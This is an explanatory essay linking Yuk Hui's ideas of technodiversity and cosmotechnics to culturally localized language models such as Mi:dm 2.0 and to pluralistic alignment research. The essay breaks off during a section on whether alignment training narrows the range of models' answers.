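# Technodiversity, Pluralistic Alignment and Culturally Localized AI Models

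## Two kinds of diversity: values and technical systems

Technodiversity is the philosopher Yuk Hui's term for a plurality of technical systems that differ in their underlying knowledge and purposes, not only in content or appearance. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) identifies him as a professor of philosophy at the Erasmus School of Philosophy and the author of *Kant Machine*, a book on the limits of AI. Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking* includes in the idea forgotten techniques and new ways of dealing with technology that serve different purposes. Technodiversity has become relevant to AI because governments and companies now build chatbots for particular countries and languages, while researchers try to make a single chatbot serve people whose values conflict. Both efforts respond to human diversity, but possibly to different kinds.

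### One dilemma, three chatbots

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how three general chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded to ten dilemmas. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad that would transform their future, but their ageing parents need regular support, the younger siblings cannot manage alone, and the extended family says it is the eldest's duty to stay. Two other AI models scored the chatbots' advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average score across all dilemmas and chatbots was 4.23 in English with no country named, 3.98 in Korean, and 3.77 in English with the sentence "I am from South Korea" added.

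The advice's average score dropped by a little under half a point. Each average is based on thirty answers, and the two judges agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575). The judges also knew from the scoring instructions which country the person came from, so part of the drop may come from the judging rather than the advice.

Telling a chatbot where the user comes from changes its answers less than telling it to answer as someone from that country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the two instructions on survey questions for thirteen country conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.166 from its baseline answers in English when the prompt named the user's country, and 0.193 when the prompt told it to answer as someone from there. But they moved only 0.007 and 0.031 closer, respectively,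 to the answers of real respondents. General models also seem to reflect that societies differ, but not by how much. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that models understated the variation between societies in all twelve combinations of model and prompt.

"Answer as a Korean" is also a difficult instruction to follow because Koreans disagree with one another and their views have changed. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Should Care for Aging Parents?*, a survey of 7,300 households found that 20.63% agreed that supporting parents is the children's responsibility alone, while 47.59% disagreed. In 2007, 52.6% had agreed. The survey question differs from the dilemma, since someone can think the state should help and still think the eldest should stay. But a chatbot that reproduced the majority view from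 2007 would now express a minority view.

Now suppose the person asks a model trained in Korea, such as Mi:dm 2.0 from the Korean telecommunications company KT. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes it as internalizing the values and "cognitive frameworks" of Korean society. Jeripity Venkata did not test a Korean-built model, so no matching score exists. Even if Mi:dm's advice matched the general chatbot's word for word, Mi:dm would still be a separate program with its own training text and owner, whereas the chatbot told to answer as a Korean is the general chatbot with one extra sentence in its input.

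### How a chatbot comes by its answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The larger version of Mi:dm has 11.5 billion weights. Anything in the text that helps prediction can affect them, including the way people write about duty to parents.

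A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably give advice, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers. Typically, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the chatbot toward answers that would rate highly. The raters' tastes can therefore influence its advice. Jeripity Venkata suggests that most raters come from English-speaking, individualist societies and may rate advice that favours personal autonomy as more helpful. The experiment did not test this, and the make-up of English-language text could produce the same lean on its own. An instruction such as "answer as a Korean" changes the text from which the model predicts, but not the model's weights.

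Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable computers can run, inspect or fine-tune the model. Others keep the weights and sell access through a service. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which compares the Korean open-weight model K-EXAONE with Google's Gemini, notes that a user can keep an open model fixed and rerun it indefinitely, whereas the version behind a commercial service can change over time. Open weights also mean that a "local" model may be a fine-tuned version of a foreign one. KT, however, trained Mi:dm from scratch and then released the weights under a permissive licence.

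Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* illustrates it with DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), an old computer command that tried to guess what a user wanted when they mistyped an instruction. DWIM had one user at a time, but a chatbot with a billion users has to deal with people who want different things.

### Gardels and Russell on whose values

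An April 2024 essay by Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, may be the best-known popular statement of that difficulty. *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* argues that no single conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples, so there is no one set of "human values" with which to align a machine. Gardels contrasts an early OpenAI mission statement, which said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", with a rule from China's internet regulator that generated content should "embody core socialist values". He recalls the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee telling him that every cultural zone will censor something. He also cites Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who says that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways and that Europe must avoid a "strategic dependency" on American firms. Gardels admits that his sketch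 of East and West risks essentialism, and the Korean survey figures suggest that this concern is justified.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected, in a reply that Gardels printed in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows in the field plans to install one universal set of values. On Russell's proposal, machines would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while remaining uncertain about it, and could in principle keep a separate model for every person on Earth. He also offers a simple case. Let a machine choose the action *a* that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities,

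U(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a),

where uᵢ(a) measures how much person *i* would like the result. If an action affects only people in China, everyone else's terms stay constant and drop out of the comparison, so the choice depends on Chinese preferences alone. Where an action affects both Chinese and American people, there will be trade-offs, but Russell notes that the UN or any other decision-maker would face them too.

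This seems a good answer to the claim that differing values make alignment impossible, provided one accepts that utilities can be added across people. Russell does not address Mensch's complaint about dependency, which Gardels's essay treats as the same worry. If an American company ran a machine that predicted every French preference perfectly, France would still be dependent on that company.

### Wanting different things and using different means

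Diversity of values means that people want different things. Diversity of technical systems means that the systems people use differ in how they work, who runs them and what they are for. Either can exist without the other. In a block of flats with one boiler and a thermostat in every room, one tenant keeps the bedroom at 17 degrees and another at 23, so one system serves different preferences. Two farmhouses whose owners both want 20 degrees may use different systems. One draws hot water from a district plant that a utility runs for profit, while the other has a stove that burns wood from the family's own land and is also used for cooking.

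Telling a general chatbot to answer as a Korean changes its answers but not the underlying system. That may be enough for many purposes, but some people also want not to depend on a particular supplier, and no prompt can give them that. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company makes a Cantonese model, as saying that AI has become so essential that nobody wants to rely on a supplier "who can turn it off". Diversity of values and diversity of technical systems are therefore distinct but not independent, because people can hold values about which technical systems there should be.

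### Seven levels of difference

Models can be alike in one respect and different in another, so the phrase "different system" is too imprecise for comparing them. The comparisons that follow use the seven provisional levels below. These levels do not come from Hui or from alignment research, and the boundaries between some of them are unclear.

*Outputs* are what a system writes. The Korean company Upstage tested its own model, Solar Open 2, against the Chinese DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Solar Open 2 won 44.1% of the turns and lost 26.6%. It adds that a model can be fluent in Korean "while still defaulting to a foreign frame".

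*Value targets* are the values that developers or the law set for a model to promote, such as the "core socialist values" of the Chinese rule. Models with different targets can still produce similar outputs. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires on moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On one questionnaire, the similarity score tilted toward Americans by 0.30 on average, and the tilt was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

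*Data and language* are the texts a model learns from and their languages. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) used two models to simulate voters in South Korea's 2025 presidential election. EXAONE, trained mainly on Korean, overestimated the conservative candidate by 17.2 points, and Qwen3, trained mainly on Chinese, erred by a comparable amount in the other direction. The difference in training text is the likely cause, though the models also came from separate training pipelines. Training a model on Korean does not ensure that it represents Koreans accurately, since EXAONE was slightly less accurate than Qwen3 over five elections.

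*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) hints that a model's *internal representations*, the patterns of numbers inside it as it processes text, might fail to differ between languages. In one test of words like "this" and "that", Chinese speakers split 52.0% to 44.5% between two interpretations, while English speakers split 81.5% to 18.5%. The models' answers differed between the two languages by 6% at most. This would be expected if a model used much the same representation for both languages, but the test observed only the models' behaviour.

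*Learning method* is the procedure that turns data into a working system. Mi:dm learns by predicting the next token, as general chatbots do. The kind of machine Russell describes, built around explicit and uncertain models of each person's preferences, would learn differently.

*Hardware and cloud* are the chips and data centres a model needs. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, DeepSeek's V4 model is optimized for Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and Chinese suppliers hold nearly half of China's AI chip market, up from under 10% before the American export controls of 2022. By contrast, Ahn (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that South Korea's government will give its chosen developers more B200 processors, which the American company Nvidia makes.

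*Ownership and purpose* concern who controls a system and what they want it for. SK Telecom's model A.X K2 had support from South Korea's science ministry under a "Sovereign AI" programme (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *A.X K2 Technical Report*). According to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026), the programme's aim is a domestic foundation model, a general model on which others can build.

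The table applies the levels to the opening case. Each column records how a chatbot differs from the general chatbot with no added instruction.

| Level | General chatbot told to answer as a Korean | Mi:dm 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Somewhat different | Probably different; not measured on this dilemma |
| Value targets | Same training target; the prompt supplies a temporary one | Korean values as a stated goal |
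| Data and language | Same | Korean-centred text and tokenizer, plus some English web text rewritten into Korean |
| Internal representations | Same network, different activity in it | Separate network; degree of difference unknown |
| Learning method | Same | Same kind |
| Hardware and cloud | Same | Any suitable processors, since the weights are open |
| Ownership and purpose | Same | A Korean company, which wants to speed up AI adoption in Korea |

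### Plural systems or local surfaces

A localized model is one that developers have trained or adapted for a particular country, language or culture. Such models could be different technical systems or local versions of the same system. If they are different systems, a Korean, an Arabic and a French model are based on different knowledge and serve different purposes, as the wood stove and the district plant do. If they are versions of the same system, they share a learning method, a narrow range of hardware and much the same purpose, but differ in outputs, value targets and part of their data, as flats differ in their thermostat settings.

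KT comes close to the first answer when it presents Mi:dm as a model that reasons from within Korean society and does not merely process Korean. Hui comes close to the second. In an interview with Gardels, quoted by the P2P Foundation, he said that better Chinese algorithms or 5G would still "contribute to the mono-technological culture". He also argues in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, published in e-flux, that replacing America with China or Russia would only continue the same geopolitics.

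Hui was talking about social credit and mobile networks, so applying his point to language models takes further argument. Real cases are also more mixed than either answer allows. Gordon reports that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has launched an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax built for it. DeepSeek V4 uses different chips from American models but is still a language model like them. People who agree on all the facts about such models could still disagree about whether they are different technical systems, because some count different data and value targets as enough, while others look for a difference in knowledge and purpose.

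## Cosmotechnics and technodiversity: definitions and argument

Yuk Hui is among those who call two technical systems different only if they differ in knowledge and purpose. To explain why, he begins by asking whether technology is one thing that all humans share or many things.

### One technology or many

In Kant's sense, an antinomy is a pair of contradictory claims that each seem to have a sound argument. Hui (2024) sets out an antinomy of technology in *Machine and Sovereignty*, a book on technology and the state, as he also did in a 2017 e-flux essay. The thesis is that technology is an anthropological universal. All human groups make tools, and the basic functions of tools everywhere are to store memory outside the head, as writing does, and to free the body's organs for other tasks. The antithesis is that technology is not universal, because particular cosmologies enable and constrain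 it in ways that go beyond usefulness. A cosmology is a people's understanding of how the world is ordered and where they stand in it.

Hui accepts both claims, using a distinction from the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan. A *technical tendency* is a solution that can appear anywhere, at any time, because it follows from the laws of nature. Wheels, for example, are round in every civilization that has them. A *technical fact* is the particular object that results when a tendency is realized in a given environment. The Inuit cut up a whale with one kind of knife and a caribou with another, and Japanese knives differ from both.

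This environment has an external part, such as climate and materials, and an internal part, the group's customs and traditions. Leroi-Gourhan saw religious tradition in the handle of a Sámi spoon and traced the bowl of a Japanese spoon to the shell that people had once tied to a stick. Hui adds cosmology to the internal part. He also treats technical facts as a tendency in their own right, a lasting pressure toward diversity that counters the pressure toward sameness.

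These examples are not enough to support the antithesis. The difference between whales and caribou would explain why the two knives differ, without any appeal to cosmology, and the two spoons do the same job. Almost anyone could agree that a universal human capacity takes local forms. Selling the same phone worldwide in different colours would fit that claim. Hui needs the stronger claim that a people's view of the world affects what they count as technical knowledge and what they want tools for. His main evidence for it comes from China.

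### Qi, Dao and the butcher's knife

Hui calls technology in this stronger sense cosmotechnics. His preliminary definition, in e-flux, is "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities", which include both crafts and art. Cultures can differ in their morality, in their picture of the cosmos, and in how their technical activities bring the two together. Roughly, a craft is part of a cosmotechnics when doing it well is also a way of living in line with the order of the world.

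*The Question Concerning Technology in China* (Hui, 2016) examines the Chinese case through two concepts. *Qi* (器) means a tool or vessel, and is a different word from the more familiar *qi* meaning breath or energy. *Dao* (道) means the way, both the order of the cosmos and the right course for a human life. In Hui's account, each depends on the other, because tools give Dao a form that people can perceive and Dao makes tools more than merely useful.

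Hui illustrates this with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. A butcher has used one knife for nineteen years, and its edge is still fresh because he guides the blade through the gaps between the joints, while other butchers hack at bone. He tells his lord that he cares about the Dao, which goes beyond skill. Hui can grant that mechanics alone could explain the sharp edge. The butcher's knife may be the same as anyone else's, but he differs in what he thinks he knows when he cuts well and why he wants to know it.

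In the nineteenth century, after military defeats by Western powers, Chinese reformers hoped to import Western machines while keeping Chinese thought as the foundation. Hui thinks this was a mistake because it separates Dao from Qi and assumes that a foreign tool brings no way of life with it. In *Philosophy of Technology in China*, Lovink (2017) reports Hui's view that, as a result, "China is on the same technological time-axis as the West". A localized chatbot that adds national values to a general-purpose model resembles the reformers' plan, and Hui's objection seems to apply to it too.

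The Chinese case is better evidence than the spoons because it describes a difference in knowledge and purpose, but it mostly shows how philosophers interpreted tools. A story about an ideal butcher cannot settle whether ordinary Chinese butchers, potters and canal builders worked with different technical knowledge because of the Dao. Historians of technology would need to investigate that.

### The argument for technodiversity

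In the sixth chapter of *Machine and Sovereignty* Hui moves from describing different technologies to arguing that the world needs them. He sets technodiversity beside biodiversity and *noodiversity*, his term for the diversity of knowledge, customs, cosmologies and values that arise in particular places. He thinks multiculturalism has failed to protect noodiversity because it relies on tolerance, a moral attitude that emotional manipulation can undo, and he reproaches postcolonial thought for neglecting technology. With the steps put in order, his argument runs roughly as follows:

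1. Values and customs last only where technologies support them in everyday life.
2. A single technical system is spreading and displacing the others.
3. One technical system cannot support many ways of life for long.
4. So a diversity of values cannot last without a diversity of technical systems.
5. People have to keep creating that technical diversity, because preserving what remains of it is not enough.

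Hui does not state step 3 outright, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Write S(t, v) for "technology *t* supports way of life *v*". The claim that every way of life needs some technology is

∀v ∃t S(t, v),

which is compatible with a single technology supporting them all,

∃t ∀v S(t, v).

Every lock needs a key, but one master key may open every lock in the building.

**Values need technical support.** Here Hui follows his teacher, the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that technical objects support memory and therefore thought. On this view, customs are a "second nature" that people keep up by using things every day. The claim is plausible for practices that depend on equipment. A community that loses its looms will probably lose its weaving and much of what its weavers know. The claim is less clear for general values such as honesty or duty to one's parents, which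 people can keep while replacing nearly every tool they own.

**One system is displacing the others.** Hui calls it *monotechnology* because it spreads worldwide and is taken to be the only option. His evidence is mainly historical. Leroi-Gourhan described groups as permeable, adopting some foreign techniques, rejecting others and adapting what they took. Industrial and military technology removed much of that choice. In the nineteenth century, a country in the Far East that declined to import it risked defeat and colonization. Railways then changed economies and, Hui argues, made products, tastes and values more alike. He also predicts that traditions that cannot be digitized will gradually die out.

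ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity* (2026), the programme for a symposium at which Hui spoke, similarly says that a small number of companies in a few places dominate AI. But concentrated ownership does not by itself show that there is a single technical system, and Hui gives no count of systems in any period. He argues that today's wide choice of consumer goods, an apparent counterexample, only multiplies options on a homogeneous base of values and technologies. That may well be right, but it makes the claim that there is a single system hard to refute unless he also specifies what a second one would look like.

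The smartphone seems to be a counterexample to the claim that one system cannot support many ways of life. A Muslim can use one to read the Quran, check prayer times in an app and find the direction of Mecca with the compass, even though engineers in another country designed the phone for other purposes. A Catholic and an atheist may use much the same model. The Muslim's tradition can still flourish, and the phone may even help people practise it more often.

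*Machine and Sovereignty* gives an older example that supports the objection. Stiegler pointed out that without alphabetic writing there would be no Greek literature, and nobody could now read Homer or Plato, even though dialects disappeared as the alphabet spread. The Greeks had adapted that alphabet from the Phoenicians. Hui also cites Walter Benjamin's argument that mechanical reproduction freed art from ritual and opened it to mass participation. Hui accepts that standardization can have these effects, so he cannot claim that a standard, foreign technology always destroys local culture.

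Hui's defenders have at least three replies. The phone is only one of the tradition's supports, alongside the mosque, teachers, a calendar and verses learned by heart. The phone may also change the tradition slowly, for instance if believers stop memorizing verses because they can search for them, though nobody can know this without studying believers. The best reply is that the company behind a phone's software keeps control of it and can remove an app or stop updating the device, whereas no Phoenician could withdraw the alphabet or alter its letters overnight once the Greeks had it.

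The replies support only a weaker version of step 3. A technology is an unreliable support for a way of life when someone who does not share that way of life can change its terms, and when no alternative remains. This gives people a good reason to want many independent suppliers, but less reason to want technologies based on different cosmologies, which is Hui's actual goal.

**People have to create diversity.** Hui argues that a community has to invent technologies that suit its place under present conditions, rather than preserve old ones. He warns that technology and place never fit each other from the start. He calls the biologist E. O. Wilson's proposal to set aside half the planet for other species insufficient rather than wrong. In e-flux he doubts that anyone can restore "indigenous natures", since modern technology has already transformed them. He is equally wary of localism and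 nationalism. His argument seems right, though limited, because preserving a tool does not preserve people's reasons for using it.

However, invention is expensive, and spending on it may be dangerous while one's neighbours spend on weapons. Hui himself raises the objection that a community that goes its own way might also need its own military technology, or else suffer the fate of the Paris Commune, which the French army crushed with Bismarck's help. He answers that if everybody reasons like this, humanity has no future but self-destruction, and that people who are free to adopt technologies are also free to renounce them. This is a reason for all countries to disarm together, but it leaves open what a single town or country should do while the others remain armed.

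### Adoption, adaptation and Android

Hui also defends technodiversity as a condition of democracy, which he understands as collective self-determination. A community governs itself only if it can develop its own protocols and tools. He thinks letting everyone vote on global issues by smartphone would not be enough, because voters could choose between A and B but could not add other options.

Hui distinguishes adaptation from adoption. People *adapt* to a technology when they fit themselves to an environment that someone else controls, as social media users do each time a company changes the interface or the algorithm. They *adopt* a technology when they take it up for their own purposes and can experiment with how it works. An animal in a changing climate has to adapt or disappear, and Hui thinks citizens should not be in that position with their software.

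Hui uses Android, the operating system for phones, to argue that open-source software does not by itself solve the problem, even though anyone may read and modify the code. Many programmers contributed to Android as an open-source project, but Google decides which applications remain and which phones can install the latest version. Hui asks whether this is democratization or a strategy for absorbing other people's creativity. Google's control has limits, because a company can copy the open code and build a separate system, as Amazon did for its tablets. In practice, though, a company that does this loses Google's app store, which few can do without.

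Hui never offers a checklist, but his text supplies three tests for a technology that is supposed to add to technodiversity:

- *Adoption*: people use it for their own ends and can change how it works.
- *Knowledge and purpose*: it rests on different knowledge from the dominant system and serves a different purpose.
- *Control*: power over it does not return to one owner.

In terms of the seven levels of difference, adoption and control mostly concern ownership and purpose, along with hardware and cloud. Different knowledge would have to appear in the learning method, the data or perhaps the internal representations. A technology can pass one test and fail another. For example, a town that runs standard software on its own servers has control but no difference in knowledge. Hui does not rank the tests, but the test of knowledge and purpose must be the essential one if technodiversity is to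 mean more than independence from suppliers.

### A social network built on groups

Hui has helped build an alternative himself. In the early 2010s he was a postdoctoral researcher at IRI, an institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, where he worked on a new kind of social network with Harry Halpin of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. In *Collective Individuation*, Hui and Halpin (2012) criticize existing networks for taking the individual as the basic unit and treating social relationships as simple ties between individuals.

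That design has a history. In the chapter that Hui (2013) presents in *Collective Individuation in UnLikeUs Reader*, he and Halpin trace it to the psychologist Jacob Moreno, who was charting social networks in the 1930s, long before Facebook. In mathematical terms, such a network is a graph

G = (V, E),

where V is a set of points that stand for people and E is a set of lines that stand for the ties between them. A group then has no independent existence, since it is just some of the points and the lines among them. Hui and Halpin argue that this picture is not neutral. Designers who imagine society as points and lines will invent tools for points and lines, such as a personal profile and a list of friends.

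Their alternative draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who thought that individuals and groups take shape together. IRI's project description outlines a prototype based on groups, with tools for users to create and administer them and an emphasis on anonymity in social interaction. An engineer, Julia Anaya, was to build the system. The Office of Naval Research Global, part of the United States Navy, funded the project. This seems at odds with Hui's later call to renounce militarism, but it does not show who would have controlled the finished network.

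The prototype gives the phrase "different knowledge" a concrete meaning. It replaces one theory of society with another and changes the software's basic unit to match, while the web, the servers and the programming languages could all stay the same. So software can differ in a way that matters to Hui without requiring a separate technological civilization. The difference also has little to do with nations, since Hui and Halpin contrast Simondon with Moreno rather than China with the West, and the contrast doesn't depend on a cosmology.

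The project is much weaker as a demonstration that such systems can survive. In *Another Social Network is Possible!*, Halpin and Lovink (2022) call Stiegler's part in this work between 2011 and 2014 "an obscure yet important episode". Few people know about the design, and it has not displaced anything. A social network is useful only if other people are on it, so a better theory of groups may not be enough to make anyone leave Facebook.

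The table applies the three tests to the cases so far. The entries are judgements, and some depend on facts about actual users.

| Case | Adoption | Different knowledge and purpose | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Partial: programmers contribute, but most users adapt | Little difference from other phone systems | Returns largely to Google |
| Scripture on a smartphone | Yes, for the believer's own ends | Different purpose, same technical knowledge | Stays with the phone and app companies |
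| Group-based social network | Intended: users create and run groups | Yes, a different theory of society | Depends on who runs the servers |

### *Kant Machine* and the moral machine

In *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026) asks whether machines can be intelligent or moral and whether there could be an algorithm for perpetual peace. One section covers AI alignment and moral norms. According to ICI Berlin, the book mentions neither cosmotechnics nor technodiversity, so any application of those ideas to language models has to come from Hui's earlier books or from other people.

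Hui's book proposes a "Kant test" to go beyond the Turing test, in which a machine passes if its conversation resembles a human's. As David Roome explains in *Book Review* (2026), Hui wants to know whether a machine can be moral, not just whether it can imitate moral talk. For Kant, being moral requires autonomy, which means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason. Current systems fail because they follow rules that others have set. A programmer could make a machine check whether everyone could act on a given principle, as Kant's ethics demands, but the machine would still be applying the programmer's criterion.

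In a July 2026 interview summarized by Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui says that how to make AI follow human norms is the wrong question, because norms differ between cultures and even within a country, and because a machine cannot be morally autonomous. The second reason seems a poor objection to alignment as most researchers understand it, since a system can do what people intend without being a moral agent. Hui's worry makes more sense if it is about the people who use AI. He says that nobody should outsource judgement to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

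His point that norms differ within a country is awkward for localized models as well as for universal ones. If Koreans disagree about what an eldest child owes to ageing parents, a Korean model has the same problem as an American one, on a smaller scale. Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, agrees with Hui that alignment cannot be a neutral encoding of shared values, and warns that appeals to national or cultural values risk treating divided communities as if they were homogeneous. For Lee, alignment is a political matter of how people negotiate norms and hold the responsible institutions to account. (Lee's main quarrel with the book is over recursivity, the way a system takes its own results back in as input, which he thinks Hui stretches over too many different operations.)

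Hui's use of Kant is in some tension with his concept of cosmotechnics. Kant's moral law is the same for every rational being, whereas cosmotechnics assumes that the union of morality and cosmos differs between cultures. The two can probably coexist if Hui uses Kant only to show what machines cannot do, and leaves the content of morality to the communities that use the machines. But then he needs to explain how communities with different moralities should settle their disputes.

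### Boundaries, measurement and conflict

Hui gives no rule for telling one cosmotechnics from another. His Chinese example includes Daoist and Confucian versions, and in *Machine and Sovereignty* a locality can be as small as a village, so there might be a handful of cosmotechnics in the world or many thousands. Critics could also object that speaking of "Chinese" cosmotechnics is cultural essentialism, because it attributes a fixed character to people who disagree with one another and change.

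One could answer that languages have fuzzy borders too. Linguists argue over what counts as a dialect, but Korean and Arabic are clearly different languages. The same chapter also suggests that Hui does not equate place with ethnic identity, since he hopes technodiversity will "address the question of locality beyond identity". These points are a fair defence of the concept for clear cases, but localized language models are borderline cases, where people most need to know what Hui would count as a difference.

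Without a rule for telling systems apart, there can be no measure of technodiversity either. Ecologists have several measures of biodiversity. A common one is the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of all the individual organisms that belong to species *i*. The index is zero if there is only one species, and it rises as species become more numerous and more equal in number. Now suppose that ten countries each have their own language model, with equal shares of use. If these are ten technical systems, H is ln 10, or about 2.3. If they are one system with ten local surfaces, H is 0. The formula cannot tell anyone which classification is right.

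Hui might reply that counting is the wrong approach. Even biodiversity, he writes, is more than the number of species, because it includes the environments that let species coexist. The three tests also offer a rough substitute for a measure. One can grade a system by how far users can change it, what theory it rests on, and what would happen if its supplier withdrew. People might grade the same system differently, but they would at least be disagreeing about specific facts. Researchers could try this on past computing programmes, including the Soviet and Chilean ones.

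The most serious gap in Hui's argument seems to be its lack of a procedure for resolving conflicts. For example, two towns might share a river. The upper town wants a dam for its data centre, but the lower town's fishing and yearly rites depend on the river's natural flow. Each town's technology may suit its own place perfectly and still conflict with the other's. Stuart Russell's sum of utilities would at least yield a decision. Hui offers nothing comparable, and in *Kant Machine* he denies that an algorithm could arbitrate between rival universal claims. He holds instead that "conflicts are necessary, but wars are not unavoidable" (quoted in Roome).

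Lee finds this part of the book more persuasive than the rest. Hui argues that peace develops gradually through negotiation, hospitality, law, trade and federation, and that no superintelligent machine can calculate it from above. Lee adds that Hui gives no criterion for when this process has converged. Perhaps a philosopher of technology need not write river treaties, since courts and governments already do that. Still, technodiversity would probably make their work harder. Towns that share a technical system also share units, records and experts, which help them agree on what a dam would do to the river, while towns with different technical knowledge might have to negotiate even that.

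## Pluralistic alignment: three definitions and their limits

Hui leaves open how people with different moralities should settle their disputes, a problem alignment researchers have worked on directly. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems represent or serve many differing values instead of one average preference. Most of its methods assume a single shared system. If one chatbot could treat every group fairly, there would be less need for technodiversity.

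### Principles that people accept for different reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), who works at DeepMind, argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moralities can all regard as fair, not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building it into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on those who reject it.

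He considers three ways to find them. People may already agree on some principles for different reasons, as religious and secular people do about human rights. They might ask what they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or social position, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". Or they might combine their views by voting, discussion or a formula. Each approach has gaps. Human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals, so they offer little guidance on what a chatbot should tell an eldest child with a job offer abroad. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every formula for combining people's rankings violates some very mild condition of reasonableness.

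### How an average erases a minority

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already combines people's views by a formula, because it usually trains one model to predict many people's ratings. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* that this fits the model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise.

Suppose that 100 people rate three possible replies to the eldest child from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

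| Reply | Each of 80 people | Each of 20 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Stay with your parents | 2 | 9 | 3.4 |
| Here is the case for each | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Training toward the highest average rating favours the reply "take the job", which a fifth of the people find almost worthless. With enough of this training, the chatbot gives that reply nearly every time, so the minority's view almost never appears in its answers. Recruiting more raters would not help if the proportions stayed the same.

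A different formula can change the result. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of them,

w = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where uᵢ is person *i*'s rating and α sets how much the formula favours the people who are worst off. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) With α = 0 it gives the ordinary average, which ranks the options exactly as Stuart Russell's sum of utilities does. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts. At α = 0.5, "take the job" scores about 6.8 and the balanced reply still scores 7.0, so the balanced reply wins.

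No calculation can determine which α is fair. The formula also assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that people can trade off all their values on a single scale. Many philosophers who believe in plural values reject the second assumption.

### Three definitions

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic. Let M be the model, x a question and y an answer.

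*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Let W(x) be the set of all reasonable answers to x. The model is Overton-pluralistic if

M(x) = W(x),

which it can achieve by combining them all in one response.

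*Steerable pluralism* requires that, for every attribute a in a list A, the model's answer M(x, a) to a query x faithfully reflect a. The attributes can be, for example, values, schools of thought or groups.

*Distributional pluralism* concerns a population G. The model must give each answer as often as that population does:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every y.

The Korean survey question about whether children alone are responsible for supporting their parents shows how the three definitions differ. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would present the arguments for the children's duty, for sharing it with the state, and for parents providing for themselves, all in one reply. A steerable chatbot would reason from what children owe their parents if told to answer from a Confucian standpoint, and would argue differently if told to put personal freedom first. A distributional chatbot, asked a thousand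 times, would agree about 206 times, disagree about 476 times and do neither about 318 times, matching the proportions among the survey's respondents.

Someone deciding what to do about their own parents would probably want the Overton reply, because the distributional chatbot would give them one answer drawn at random from the views people hold. The distributional chatbot would suit a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for it. The two aims can also conflict, since a reasonable view that 2% of people hold belongs in every Overton reply but in only 2% of distributional ones.

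Each definition leaves a decision open. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many makes bad arguments look as credible as good ones. Steerable pluralism requires a list of permitted attributes, and a broad attribute such as "Korean" invites stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires a target population, and the model will repeat that population's harmful opinions as often as its members hold them.

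### Did alignment training narrow the answers?

In pretraining, a model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs in the text, including the different opinions of the people who wrote it. Alignment training does not reward this matching. Sorensen and colleagues therefore suspected that it reduces distributional pluralism, and compared models before and after alignment on survey questions and a personality questionnaire. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they diverge.

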